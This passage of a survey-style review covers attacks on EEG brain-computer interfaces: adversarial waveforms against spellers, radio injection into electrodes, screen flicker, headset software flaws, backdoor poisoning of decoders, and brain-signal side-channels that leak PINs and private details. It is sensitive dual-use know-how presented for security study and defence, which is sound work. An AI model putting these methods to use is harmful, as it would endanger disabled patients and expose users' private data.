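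Clean accuracy didn't predict who was vulnerable. Five people had perfect scores before the attack, and the attacker's success against them ranged from 3% to 96%. Each person spelled only 14 test characters, so one mistake changes a clean score by seven points, but the small test alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. A manufacturer that tested an attack on two or three users could easily misjudge how secure its speller was.

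### Why a fixed waveform matters

The earliest attacks needed the complete trial to compute a perturbation. Wu compared this to trying to alter a voice command by recording all of it first, but the phone has already received the command by the time the perturbation is ready. The speller attack avoids this problem because the attacker prepares the waveform beforehand from training recordings and can add it as soon as a flash or flicker begins.

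In their 2021 review, Wu and colleagues named the four requirements of those earliest attacks and judged which of them each later study had removed. They assessed the speller study as follows.

| Constraint | What it demands of the attacker | Removed by the speller study? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-specificity | A new perturbation for every trial | Yes |
| Channel-specificity | A different perturbation for every electrode | No |
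| Non-causality | The complete trial before the attack can begin | Yes |
| Synchronisation | The exact moment at which the trial starts | No |

Zhang and colleagues also tested both spellers with the attack waveform arriving late. The attack on the P300 speller quickly lost its effect, and the user's own characters came back. The attack on the SSVEP speller still worked fairly well, as one would expect if the decoder detects a rhythm largely regardless of when it starts.

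The universal perturbations described in the previous section also removed the constraints of trial-specificity and non-causality. According to the review, they partly removed the other two constraints, because shorter versions that covered fewer electrodes still had some effect.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers had complete knowledge of the P300 decoder and recordings from the person under attack. An outsider would probably have neither. A P300 waveform built from one ALS patient's recordings almost never worked on another patient. Against a second decoder trained on the same patient, the attacker's average success rate was 38%, compared with 55% on the original decoder. SSVEP waveforms usually worked on other people. This difference makes sense, because a P300 decoder is fitted to one person's brain responses, while every user of an SSVEP speller looks at the same set of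 flicker rates. Zhang and colleagues left the poor transfer between P300 users for future research.

Like the attacks in the previous section, this attack assumed access to the signal and separate control of each electrode. For the P300 speller, the attacker would also have to know which row or column was flashing at each moment. Other researchers have tried to interfere with EEG from outside the device. The next section describes one such attack, a remote takeover of a virtual keyboard.

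The main P300 results came from only two people, and the SSVEP results came from only the 8 of 35 people in the dataset who scored highest without an attack. Wu and colleagues wrote in their review that the field still needed real-world experiments to show that such attacks were practical.

No user was present to see the wrong letters appear. Zhang and colleagues expected that most people would stop using a speller that kept making mistakes. They were more worried about people with no other way to communicate. An attacker could change what such a person was saying, or the person might give up, and doctors might then conclude that they could not communicate. Clinicians also use the P300 and SSVEP to assess patients with disorders of consciousness, where a false reading could lead to a wrong diagnosis. An attacker who waited for a critical moment would give the user less warning than one who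 caused constant errors.

### Later attacks and defences

The most direct follow-up came from Wu's own laboratory. Wu and colleagues replaced the fitted waveform with a simple periodic signal, and the attacker needed to know only the flicker rate of the desired character. They report that the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against CCA and its multi-band version, and that it removed all four constraints. They tested it on two existing datasets, so this result was also offline. Researchers outside that laboratory reported in *Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) that perturbations not tailored to a particular signal could fool several EEG networks. This supports the general idea but does not replicate the attack on spellers.

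Some defences use adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed examples. Ahmadi, Kuhestani and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Brain-to-Brain Communication Channels Using Adversarial Training on SSVEP EEG*, trained a neural network to recognise SSVEPs and tested it with five standard attacks. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 24% on one public dataset and 9% on another. *Adversarial Neural Network Training for Secure and Robust Brain to Brain Communication*, for which Ahmadi was the corresponding author, applied the same defence to event-related potentials, which include the P300, across eight datasets. The five attacks on the SSVEP network normally compute a new perturbation for each trial, so the gains don't show how well the defence works against a fixed waveform. Adversarial training also can't be applied to CCA, which has no trained parameters.

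Other proposals would change the speller itself. Dutta (2020), in *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers for Communication*, recommended shielding the EEG hardware better and using decoders that rely on features specific to each user, such as the exact delay in their response to a flicker. The P300 results partly support the second idea, because a waveform made for one person rarely worked on another. Such decoders would offer little protection against an attacker who had obtained the user's own recordings. For P300 spellers, Zhang and colleagues suggested hiding the timing of the flashes, because their attack failed when it was not synchronized with them. They added that attackers might find a method that does not depend on timing.

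## Interference through the sensor, the stimulus and the software

The speller attack depended on an attacker already being able to alter the EEG on its way to the decoder. An attacker may not need that access, because interference at any earlier step, from the stimulus to the wireless link, also changes the decoder's input. Researchers have tried aiming radio signals at the electrodes, altering what the user sees, and exploiting flaws in the headset's software.

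### How a radio signal gets into a brain recording

Each electrode connects to the amplifier through a lead, a wire that also acts as an antenna. Radio waves from phones and routers constantly reach it, but they normally do little harm because they oscillate far faster than any brain rhythm and the equipment filters out such fast signals.

The weak point is the amplifier, which has to enlarge signals measured in microvolts. A perfect amplifier would multiply every input by the same factor, so a fast wave would come out larger but at the same frequency, and a filter could remove it. Real amplifiers deviate slightly from this, and their output also varies with the strength of the wave. If that strength rises and falls slowly, the recording will contain a slow signal that didn't come from the brain. This signal lies among the frequencies of real brain rhythms, so a later filter can't remove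 it without also removing EEG. AM radios use the same effect to recover speech from a broadcast.

Making the decoder more robust would do little to stop signal injection. Bagley and colleagues point out that a strong enough injected signal can override the user's real one, so the attacker does not need to keep the perturbation small. The decoder may work as designed and still produce the attacker's command, because the signal it receives is false.

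### A speller, a drone and a meditation application

Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this effect in *Brain-Hack* to take over working BCIs. They injected false brain waves into three classes of EEG device: a research-grade system from Neuroelectrics, an open-source one from OpenBCI and a consumer headset from Muse.

Bagley and colleagues then attacked three applications, making a virtual keyboard type any character they wanted, crashing a BCI-controlled drone, and causing a meditation application to report false meditative states. They reported that the attack worked from about three metres away and through walls, and that it required no access to the BCI's software or data.

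This test used running systems, whereas the studies in the previous two sections were offline. It also removes the main objection to those studies, that the attacker must already have access to the data stream. The attacker still has to be close by, and to make the speller choose a particular letter, they must know which brain signal it links to that letter. Pushing a drone off course requires much less precision.

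### A seizure detector and a watermelon

The MIT team warned that false brain waves could also cause misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests. A few months earlier, in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) had tested interference with models that detect epileptic seizures. They too injected radio signals into an OpenBCI device from a distance. The MIT team's claim to be the first to hack an EEG device remotely at the physical layer is therefore safest if limited to taking over a working BCI.

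Hossen and colleagues attached electrodes to a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity as a scalp does, and transmitted signals towards it from about a metre away. They then simulated the attack on the models offline. They scaled the recordings of the injected signals to a range comparable with the EEG in a public dataset from the University of Bonn and added them to the dataset's test segments.

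The Bonn dataset has 500 segments of 23.6 seconds each, and 100 of them show seizures. The researchers trained six models on three-quarters of the segments and tested them on the other 125, which included 25 seizures. A model that labeled every test segment normal would score 80%, and one that labeled every segment a seizure would score 20%. The table gives accuracy without interference and with three of the injected signals.

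| Model | Clean | Steady oscillation | Noise in one brain-rhythm band | Noise in another band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99% | 47% | 67% | 94% |
| Support vector machine | 99% | 29% | 27% | 98% |
| Decision tree | 98% | 88% | 62% | 85% |
| Random forest | 99% | 83% | 20% | 78% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97% | 79% | 27% | 98% |
| Convolutional network | 99% | 37% | 20% | 22% |

With noise in the first band, the random forest and the convolutional network fell from 99% to 20% because they labelled all 125 segments as seizures. The other four models also mislabelled non-seizure segments as seizures, but less often. The precision figures for this test imply that no model missed a seizure, so every error was a false alarm. Hossen and colleagues warned in their introduction that interference could also hide a real seizure, which would be more dangerous. They left to future work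 whether an attacker could choose which kind of error occurs.

The damage varied with the signal. The support vector machine scored 27% with noise in one band and 98% with noise in the other, and no model withstood every signal tested. The researchers did not tailor the signals to any model, so these were not adversarial perturbations of the kind described earlier. They also trained the models on clean recordings and did not compare the signals with ordinary interference of the same size, so part of the drop in performance may reflect how badly the models cope with any unfamiliar noise.

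The experiment shows that an outsider can put slow, brain-like signals into an EEG amplifier without touching it, and that such signals can ruin a seizure detector's performance if they are about as large as the EEG. It doesn't show that interference would reach that size in a patient's recording, because the researchers scaled the signals to that size. A watermelon also has no brain activity to compete with the injected signal.

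### Flicker on the screen

Attackers can also manipulate visual stimuli, most obviously those used by P300 and SSVEP spellers. Motor imagery is harder to attack this way because it needs no stimulus. In *Adversarial Stimuli*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022) tested whether a disturbance on the screen could still disrupt it.

This was a live experiment, unlike the seizure study. Seven people aged 23 to 31 wore a 14-channel consumer headset and played the video game Pong, imagining a throw to move the paddle up and a kick to move it down. In a warm-up, the ball stood still and the player had 15 seconds to move the paddle in the direction shown, for up to 12 points. In the full game, players scored a point each time they hit the ball. During the attack, the paddle and ball flickered at random intervals, simulating an intruder in the game's software.

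| | Normal | With flicker |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, average score out of 12 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Full game, average score | 17.1 | 8.0 |

All seven people scored lower with the flicker in both the warm-up and the full game. Upadhayay and Behzadan reported p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0013 respectively, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also concluded that the attack did more harm under time pressure, but the evidence for this is weaker. They divided each person's loss by that person's normal score for the full game but by the maximum of 12 for the warm-up, which made the warm-up losses look smaller. Dividing by the normal score in both cases gives average losses of 41% in the warm-up and 51% in the full game. A paired test on the losses calculated this way gives t = 1.90, just below the 1.94 the researchers required for significance.

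It is unclear why the flicker hurt performance. Upadhayay and Behzadan found that it weakened the 8–12 hertz rhythm that motor-imagery decoders rely on, which may have left the decoder a smaller change to detect. They had expected brain activity to follow the flicker, as it does with an SSVEP speller, but found no such response. They also doubted that the players were distracted, because the ratio of faster to slower brain rhythms, which they took as a sign of engagement, went up. That ratio measures attention only indirectly.

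A simpler explanation is that a flickering ball is harder to follow. The researchers did not have people play the same flickering game by hand, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the player rather than the BCI. They also don't report whether they varied the order of the sessions, so tiredness may account for some of the drop. Whatever the cause, the flicker made the BCI less useful without giving the attacker control over the paddle. The researchers suggested that a flickering lamp might also work, so that an attacker would not need to break into any software, but they tested only the game.

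### Flaws in headset software

The software that passes the signal to applications can also be attacked. In *I Can See Your Brain*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues analyzed the system behind home headsets that use NeuroSky's three-electrode sensor. The software interface did not check which program was requesting the data, so a malicious program on the user's computer could collect the EEG. All 31 free applications in NeuroSky's store were vulnerable to at least one attack of this kind.

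Someone within about 22 metres could also steal brain data over the air from all 156 applications in the store, without access to the user's computer. These attacks copy the data without altering them, and a later section discusses what an eavesdropper could learn.

Tarkhani, Qendro and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found more than 300 vulnerabilities in the hardware, software and networking of Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI devices, across six major routes of attack. The most serious could let a remote attacker control a device that the user operates through the BCI.

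A total like this is a poor measure of severity, because one serious flaw can matter more than a hundred minor ones. Manufacturers may also have fixed many of the flaws since. But in 2026, members of the same group were still finding unencrypted radio links, missing authentication and software prone to memory errors, a decades-old kind of bug.

They also found model files that any program on the same device could read. An outsider who gets a program onto the device could therefore learn enough about the decoder for a white-box attack.

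### The five NERVE attacks

The 2026 findings come from *NERVE Attacks*, by Tarkhani, Akkogiounoglou and colleagues, which sorts attacks on BCIs into five categories. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces*, by co-author Madhavapeddy (2026), describes them as follows.

| Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Neuro-mimetic forgery | Makes an artificial brain signal that the decoder accepts, without any data from the user |
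| Evasion via desynchronisation | Shifts the signal by a fraction of a second, so that the useful part falls outside the stretch the decoder reads |
| Replay-based hijacking | Records a real stretch of EEG and sends it again over the wireless link to repeat a command |
| Vein tapping | Exploits unencrypted links, missing authentication, readable model files and memory errors |
| Embedded backdoors | Supplies a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger disguised as, for example, an eye blink |

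The team built a tool called EEGle to search for such weaknesses and found 17 new attacks specific to neural data. It also hijacked all three tasks of a BCI game, as a later section describes.

A forged signal can fool a decoder because the decoder responds to a few features of the signal. According to Bagley and colleagues, a forgery with those features doesn't have to be biologically authentic. They add that decoders that also use the relationships between electrodes are harder to fool, because a forger has to reproduce those too. Madhavapeddy reports that large language models can readily supply the physiological details for a forged motor-imagery signal, so the forger no longer needs expertise in neuroscience.

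Desynchronisation disrupts the timing that decoders rely on. It should harm P300 decoders more than SSVEP decoders, which depend less on exact timing, as the delayed waveforms in the speller study suggested.

Replay attacks require the least skill. Bagley and colleagues write that a replay attack's success depends on whether the system checks that a signal is live or belongs to the current session, and that many systems in use check for neither.

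### Shielding and filtering

Twisted leads, ferrite parts and metal enclosures all reduce, to some degree, the radio interference that reaches the amplifier. But a fully enclosed headset would be heavy, and Hossen and colleagues cite evidence that deliberate interference can affect even shielded sensors. Shielded rooms reduce the hum of mains electricity but may not remove every source of interference, and people who use a BCI at home won't have one.

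Filters work best if they remove fast radio waves before the amplifier turns them into slow signals. Bagley and colleagues think that filters, and software that detects the statistical traces of interference in a recording, are more practical in the near term than heavy shielding. Engineers have built such detectors for other kinds of sensor, but nobody has yet adapted them to BCI hardware. Adapting them will be difficult because natural EEG is noisy and varied, and a detector that is too sensitive would reject genuine recordings.

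Another option is to change the sensor. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy estimates brain activity by shining light through the scalp and measuring changes in blood oxygen, so it has no electrode leads to act as antennas. No one has published a spoofing attack on it, but Bagley and colleagues attribute this to the novelty of the devices rather than to inherent resistance.

### Authentication and information-flow control

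Standard cryptography can protect a headset's wireless link. The headset sends each message with a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. If the code also covers a number that is never reused, the receiver can reject messages replayed over the link. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the data. Bagley and colleagues blame the gap in protection on manufacturers' failure to use these methods consistently.

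Even over a secure link, a tampered headset could send false data with a valid code, so Bagley and colleagues also recommend firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer and remote attestation, which lets the receiving computer verify what the headset is running. Recent Bluetooth versions can also measure the distance between two devices, which prevents an attacker from relaying messages from far away. But none of this helps if the false signal enters through the electrodes, because an untampered headset would measure it, sign it and send it as genuine.

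Information-flow control protects the data once they reach the phone or computer. The operating system labels sensitive data, tracks where they go and blocks transfers that the rules forbid, such as an application sending raw EEG to an unknown server. Tarkhani and colleagues built such a system, Argus, for wearable BCIs. In their tests, it was highly effective at restricting the attacks they had found, and it added less than 15% to memory use and running time.

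According to Madhavapeddy, this approach covers only the systems half of the problem. It can stop a malicious application from taking data, but a forged wave from the electrodes carries the same label as a real one. He adds that some signal attacks, including desynchronisation, have no published defence. As of July 2026, Bagley and colleagues knew of research prototypes but no agreed security standard for BCI data like the one that protects web traffic.

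Flicker poses a different problem, because the headset correctly records a real brain response. Restricting access to the display software would help only if the disturbance came from the screen. Upadhayay and Behzadan asked whether training decoders, and perhaps users, with such disturbances might make them more resistant, but did not test this.

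## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data the decoder learns from. This happens earlier than interference through the electrodes or the screen, which occurs while someone is using the BCI. Most poisoning research on EEG concerns backdoors, which work in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some trials and labels them as the class they want the decoder to output. If D is the honest training set, k the trigger and y* the attacker's class, the developer unknowingly trains on

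D′ = D ∪ {(aⱼ + k, y*)},

where the aⱼ are ordinary trials. In the second stage, the decoder is in use. It handles ordinary trials normally, but it outputs y* when the attacker adds k to a trial. A wheelchair decoder with such a backdoor could pass every trial run and still turn right whenever the trigger appeared.

The decoder learns the trigger because it is the only feature the altered trials reliably share. The brain activity in these trials often doesn't match their labels, so the easiest way to reduce the error on them is to associate the trigger with the target label y*. A pattern that repeats exactly is also easier to learn than a faint brain response that differs from person to person. The unaltered trials contain no trigger, so learning it need not interfere with the decoder's real task.

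### What an accuracy test leaves out

Developers normally check a decoder on held-out trials. Those trials don't contain the trigger, so a decoder with a backdoor scores about as well as one without. Researchers therefore report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the poisoned decoder's accuracy on unaltered test trials, and the attacker wants it to match that of an honestly trained decoder. To find the attack success rate, researchers take n test trials from other classes, add the trigger, and count how many the decoder assigns to the attacker's class:

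attack success rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + k) = y*].

An attack success rate means little without a baseline from a decoder trained on clean data, since the trigger might disturb that decoder too. A decoder's ordinary errors also inflate the rate. If a two-class decoder is right 65% of the time on each class, it assigns about 35% of the other class's trials to the attacker's target class even without an attack.

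### The first test on EEG decoders

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published the first poisoning study of EEG decoders, *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*. They used public recordings of the error-related response (16 people), four-class motor imagery (nine people) and the P300 response (eight people). They tested EEGNet, DeepCNN and classical decoders that apply hand-built spatial filters and then a simple classifier.

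In each run, the poisoned trials came from one person's recordings, the test data from a second person's, and the clean training set from everyone else's. The number of poisoned trials equalled 5% of the clean set, which for the error-related response meant 137 poisoned trials and about 2,750 clean ones. The simulated attacker knew the data format and the typical signal strength but had no access to the clean recordings and didn't need to know which decoder the developer would train.

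The trigger was a faint repeating pulse that resembles common electrical interference. Unlike the P300 speller attack described earlier, this attack didn't require knowing when a trial began, and success rates stayed far above the baseline when the pulse's timing varied from trial to trial. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. Poisoned samples equal to 4% of the training set gave an average success rate of 60% on the error-related and motor-imagery tasks, and 1% was enough to reach 80% on the P300 task.

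A 2020 preprint by Meng, Huang and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper with the same title, reports fuller results. It used about twice as much poisoned data and a two-class motor-imagery dataset, so its numbers are not comparable with those above. The table shows its results for the strongest of three trigger sizes.

| Task | Decoder | Clean accuracy, honest → poisoned training | Attack success, honest → poisoned training |
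|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related response | EEGNet | 65% → 65% | 9% → 91% |
| | Classical | 65% → 66% | 8% → 96% |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 63% → 62% | 5% → 87% |
| | Classical (CSP) | 54% → 50% | 1% → 38% |
| P300 | EEGNet | 67% → 67% | 1% → 98% |
| | Classical | 64% → 61% | 8% → 99% |

Both versions describe the CSP decoder as more resilient than the others, but its resistance to the trigger is poor evidence that CSP is safe. In the preprint, that decoder scored 54% on a two-class task before any poisoning, so it had barely learned to tell the movements apart. The other classical decoders were as easy to backdoor as the neural network.

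Meng and colleagues did all of this offline, adding the trigger to stored recordings by computer. They left its delivery through real electrical interference to future work.

### Recordings borrowed from other people

A new user normally needs a calibration session. Transfer learning shortens or removes it by training the decoder on other people's recordings, which developers often download. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when someone has poisoned those recordings. The work appeared in a journal in 2023 and as a preprint in December 2024.

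Their simulated developer first aligned the recordings so that people's signals became more alike. If R̄ is the average covariance matrix of one person's trials, alignment replaces each trial X with

X̂ = R̄^(−1/2) X,

which gives every person the same average covariance. The developer then trained on the aligned data without any labelled trials from the new user. The attacker had poisoned the data before alignment, and the backdoor survived it.

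Jiang and colleagues ran their offline tests on four datasets, one of P300 responses, one of error-related responses and two of motor imagery. They treated each as a two-class task and poisoned 5% of the borrowed data. To keep ordinary errors out of the success rate, they counted only trials that the decoder had classified correctly before the trigger was added. The table averages their results over the four datasets when the poisoned trials were picked at random.

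| Decoder | Clean accuracy, honest → poisoned | Attack success, honest → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 67% → 67% | 2% → 83% |
| DeepCNN | 68% → 68% | 1% → 68% |
| ShallowCNN | 66% → 67% | 5% → 27% |

When an algorithm chose which trials to poison, the attack's average success rate rose to 87–93% for EEGNet, 83–89% for DeepCNN, and 46–62% for ShallowCNN. The gain over choosing trials at random shrank as the share of poisoned data grew.

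Jiang and colleagues suggest that ShallowCNN resists backdoors because it has little capacity to memorise the trigger. But EEGNet was designed to be compact and was the easiest of the three models to backdoor, so size can't be the whole explanation. ShallowCNN's resistance also depended on the type of trigger. A different type raised the attack's success rate on the P300 task from 32% to 65%.

### A trigger inside the signal processing

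A trigger can be a spatial filter instead of a waveform added to the recording. Many BCIs apply a spatial filter, a set of weights that mixes the electrode signals, before decoding. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a December 2024 preprint, used such a filter as the trigger.

The attacker passes a small share of the training trials through a filter and relabels them. The trained decoder then outputs the attacker's chosen label whenever the same filter is applied to its input. The attack worked in offline tests on three datasets, each from a different kind of BCI.

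Bagley and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore also plant a backdoor through the signal-processing software. A defender who searches for a foreign waveform may find nothing, because the filter only recombines signals that were already there.

### Stealth against effectiveness

Backdoors that are harder to notice tend to work less well. In the 2020 preprint, the weakest of the three trigger sizes succeeded against EEGNet 17% of the time on the error-related task, 14% on motor imagery and 6% on the P300 task, compared with 87–98% for the strongest. On the P300 task, the weakest trigger also cut EEGNet's clean accuracy from 67% to 56%. The network probably couldn't detect the trigger, so the relabelled trials acted as ordinary labelling mistakes. An accuracy test might catch such a failed backdoor.

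Choosing how much data to poison involves a similar trade-off. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, attack success rose quickly as the poisoned share went from 1% to 10%, while accuracy on clean data stayed level. But they warn that averaging many poisoned trials may reveal a fixed pattern, and EEG researchers routinely average trials.

How well a backdoor attack is hidden also depends on where one looks for it. The EEG studies judged stealth mostly by plotting a few trials before and after poisoning and by checking accuracy on clean data. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026) measured the traces that backdoors in image classifiers leave in the input, the model's internal features and its parameters. Across four datasets and three network designs, attacks that left little trace in one place often left a conspicuous one in another. If the same holds for EEG, a trigger that is invisible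 on a plot may still be detectable inside the model, but the EEG studies described here did not make that comparison.

Practical limits further restrict the attacker's options. *Professor X* (2024), which proposes another backdoor attack on EEG decoders, notes that some of the stealthiest methods from image research require control over the model's training. Others compute a new trigger for every input, which is too slow for a real-time system.

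### Why the field is exposed

EEG datasets are small, so a few altered recordings can have a large effect. The 137 poisoned trials in the error-related test equal 40% of one volunteer's trials. Researchers also pool and reuse public datasets. Meng and colleagues write that an attacker could publish a poisoned dataset for others to use, or could be someone who collects or processes the data or builds the decoder.

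Inspecting the data offers little protection. People can often spot an odd patch or a wrong label on a photograph, but nobody can tell by looking at an EEG trace which hand the subject imagined moving. Meng and colleagues add that users of a dataset rarely look at the raw signals, and that the poisoned trials in their study looked normal before and after filtering.

Attackers could poison pre-trained encoders as well as training data. In the transfer attacks described earlier, the attacker studied public encoders but did not tamper with them. A poisoned encoder could carry a backdoor into every decoder built on it. In July 2026, Bagley and colleagues, using LaBraM as their example, called this attack surface "currently unaddressed".

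None of these studies reports finding a poisoned EEG dataset or checkpoint in public circulation. The researchers planted every backdoor themselves. This is only weakly reassuring, because none of the studies set out to search public datasets, and a well-made backdoor would not show up in ordinary use.

### Filtering, fine-tuning and pruning

Ordinary signal cleaning does not reliably remove a trigger. Meng and colleagues tried three methods on EEGNet: subtracting the average of all electrodes, emphasising the difference between each electrode and its neighbours, and artifact subspace reconstruction, which removes unusually large disturbances. In most cases these had little effect on the attack, but artifact subspace reconstruction reduced its success on the error-related task, and all three methods reduced it on the P300 task for one type of trigger.

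A developer can also fine-tune the finished decoder by training it a little further on unpoisoned data. Fine-tuning on 10% of the test trials raised accuracy on clean data and lowered the attack's success, but didn't stop the attack. A short calibration session with the user may therefore offer some protection, which a BCI without calibration would lack. Jiang and colleagues report that their attack remained effective after fine-tuning.

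Pruning removes parts of the network to try to remove the backdoor. In *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, Li, Yang and colleagues compared several versions offline on three two-class motor-imagery datasets and four networks, using the same type of trigger as Meng and colleagues. The figures below are averages over the 12 combinations of dataset and network.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
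|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | 66% | 60% |
| Fine-pruning | 52% | 56% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 56% | 60% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 68% | 37% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 69% | 37% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 81% | 7% |

Fine-pruning appears to cut the attack's success rate by about two-fifths, to 56%, but it leaves the decoder's accuracy near chance. A decoder that guesses between two classes will pick the attacker's class about half the time, so the remaining 56% may have little to do with the backdoor. Evaluating a defence therefore requires both the attack success rate and the decoder's accuracy.

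Fine-tuning lowered accuracy here but raised it for Meng and colleagues. Their decoders were tested on people whose data had not been used in training, so the user's data could improve accuracy more. Without a defense, the attack succeeded against ShallowCNN 95–97% of the time, which weakens the case for it as a safer design.

Li and colleagues' own method estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the backdoor. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members. For neuron nᵢ, the value is

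φ(nᵢ) = Σ W(S) · [v(S ∪ {nᵢ}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S of other neurons, v(S) is the attack success rate with only that group, and W(S) is a weight that makes the sum an average over all orders in which neurons could join. The exact calculation is impractical for a whole network, so the method scores blocks of neurons at two scales and multiplies the scores by the connection weights. It removes the weights that score highest, retrains the rest to recover accuracy, and repeats with more weights if the result isn't good enough.

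Researchers also tested the method against three types of trigger, including one that Li, Huang and colleagues had designed to hide in the signal's frequencies. With 5% to 20% of the training data poisoned, the method cut the attacks' success rate from 73–99% to 5–29%. Attacks still succeeded most often when the most data was poisoned.

These results overstate what a real developer could achieve. To calculate v(S), the developer needs trials that contain the trigger, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious dataset doesn't know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. The method is better suited to repairing a decoder after someone has found the backdoor.

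### Checking where data and models came from

Data provenance means keeping a verifiable record of who made each recording and who has changed it since. Developers could then refuse data of unknown origin and trace a bad recording to everyone who had used it. None of the EEG backdoor studies described here tested provenance as a defense. A digital signature would reveal changes made after publication, but it wouldn't help if the attacker was the publisher or a member of the recording team. Meng and colleagues' threat model includes both possibilities.

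The closest work on pre-trained models concerns images. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) assumes that a user has only a suspect vision encoder and the image to be classified. It analyses the encoder's response to that image and flags the image if the results fall into more than one cluster. Many earlier detectors needed extra data similar to the encoder's training data, which would be hard to obtain for EEG because recordings vary with the person and the headset. No equivalent test for EEG encoders appears to have been published.

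## Private information in brain recordings

Unlike the attackers in the previous sections, someone who only wants to learn about the user does not need to interfere with the decoder, because EEG contains far more information than the command the decoder extracts.

An attacker can get this information in two ways. One is to use an application to show the user chosen images or words and check which ones evoke a recognition response, which requires control of the screen while the person is wearing the headset. The other is to mine recordings made for another purpose, such as training a motor-imagery decoder. This requires only the data, which might come from a public dataset or from the unprotected wireless links described earlier.

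### Reading the response to a chosen image

The P300 response, which spellers use to identify the letter a user wants, also follows stimuli that matter to a person. In a random list of names, people respond most strongly to their own, and they respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces. Lie-detection researchers have long tried to use these differences to show that a suspect recognises details of a crime. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) asked whether an application for a gaming headset could use similar methods to reveal private information. Their simulated attacker was an ordinary developer in the headset maker's application store, whose program could read the raw EEG and choose what appeared on the screen.

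The researchers recruited 30 computer science students and obtained usable recordings from 28, who wore a 14-electrode Emotiv headset. The students first counted how often a given digit appeared, which trained the software to recognise their P300. They then watched pictures flash for a quarter of a second each, in six tests of about 90 seconds. Afterwards, the researchers analysed the recordings and ranked the possible answers by the strength of the response.

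| Information sought | What flashed on the screen | Right on the first guess |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of a PIN | The digits 0 to 9 | About 20% |
| Bank | Debit cards | About 20% |
| Bank | Cash machines | 20–30% |
| A familiar face | Barack Obama among ten strangers | About 20% |
| Area of residence | Maps with one zone highlighted | About 30% |
| Month of birth | The names of the months | Almost 60% |

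Random guessing would be right 10% of the time for the PIN digit, 9% for the face and 8% for the birth month. The 20% success rate for the PIN digit is only five or six of the 28 people, compared with about three by guessing, so luck could explain much of that result. The birth-month result is far stronger, at about 16 people compared with two or three by guessing.

The students also helped more than a real victim might. They sat still as instructed and knew that the experiment concerned privacy. In the residence test, they counted how often their own area lit up. They had chosen the PIN for the experiment and knew they would have to enter its first digit afterwards. An earlier version of the bank test failed because the students recognised every bank's logo.

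Martinovic and colleagues also measured the gain as a reduction in entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If p(k) is the share of people whose correct answer came k-th in the ranking of K candidates, then

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k), and the reduction is 1 − H / log₂ K.

In one place they report that their best classifier reduced entropy by roughly 15–40%, and elsewhere by 10–20% for most tests, with peaks of 32% for residence and 43% for birth month. A 15% reduction for a PIN digit leaves as much uncertainty as a blind choice among seven digits instead of ten. A 43% reduction for birth month leaves about as much as a blind choice among four months instead of 12.

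### PIN codes and hidden images

A full PIN is much harder to guess than a single digit. If software could guess each of four digits with 20% accuracy, and the guesses were independent, it would guess the whole PIN correctly once in 625 attempts on average. That is 16 times better than chance, but nearly every guess would still be wrong.

In *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues tested whether brain recordings could reveal a whole PIN. Eight people supplied the PIN they used most, and each then saw it 150 times, mixed with five random codes, while wearing a 32-electrode laboratory cap. With a model trained on the same person, the software needed 5 to 10 viewings of each code to identify the real PIN for people with the clearest responses, and 30 to 40 for those with the weakest. Without such a model, it needed hundreds. The method failed for one person,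 who later said that one of the random codes was also familiar.

The test used six candidate codes, but there are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. At the study's pace of one code a second, showing every code ten times would take about 28 hours. Lange and colleagues concluded that PIN extraction "may not be a very critical threat", and worried more about questions with few possible answers, such as which of several faces belongs to a relative.

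An attacker may not need to flash codes. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Xia, Duch and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Neupane and colleagues, who inferred PINs and passwords from EEG recorded while people typed them. Their accuracy was well above chance with two headsets and three kinds of keyboard. The application only monitors the signal, so the user sees nothing odd. Xia and colleagues consider this attack much harder to detect than the 2012 attack, which they judged important in theory but easy to notice.

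In *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information* (2017), Frank, Hwu and colleagues tried to hide the images they used to probe for recognition. They recorded 27 people with a 64-electrode research system during 15 minutes of a Charlie Chaplin film. Every five seconds, a face appeared in a corner of the screen for 13.3 milliseconds. One face in four was Obama's, and the rest were a blurred stranger's. Software then compared the responses to Obama, the stranger and unaltered film, and picked the one with the strongest sign of recognition. It picked Obama for 18 of the 27 people, where guessing would give nine, and entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the answer, fell by 20.84%.

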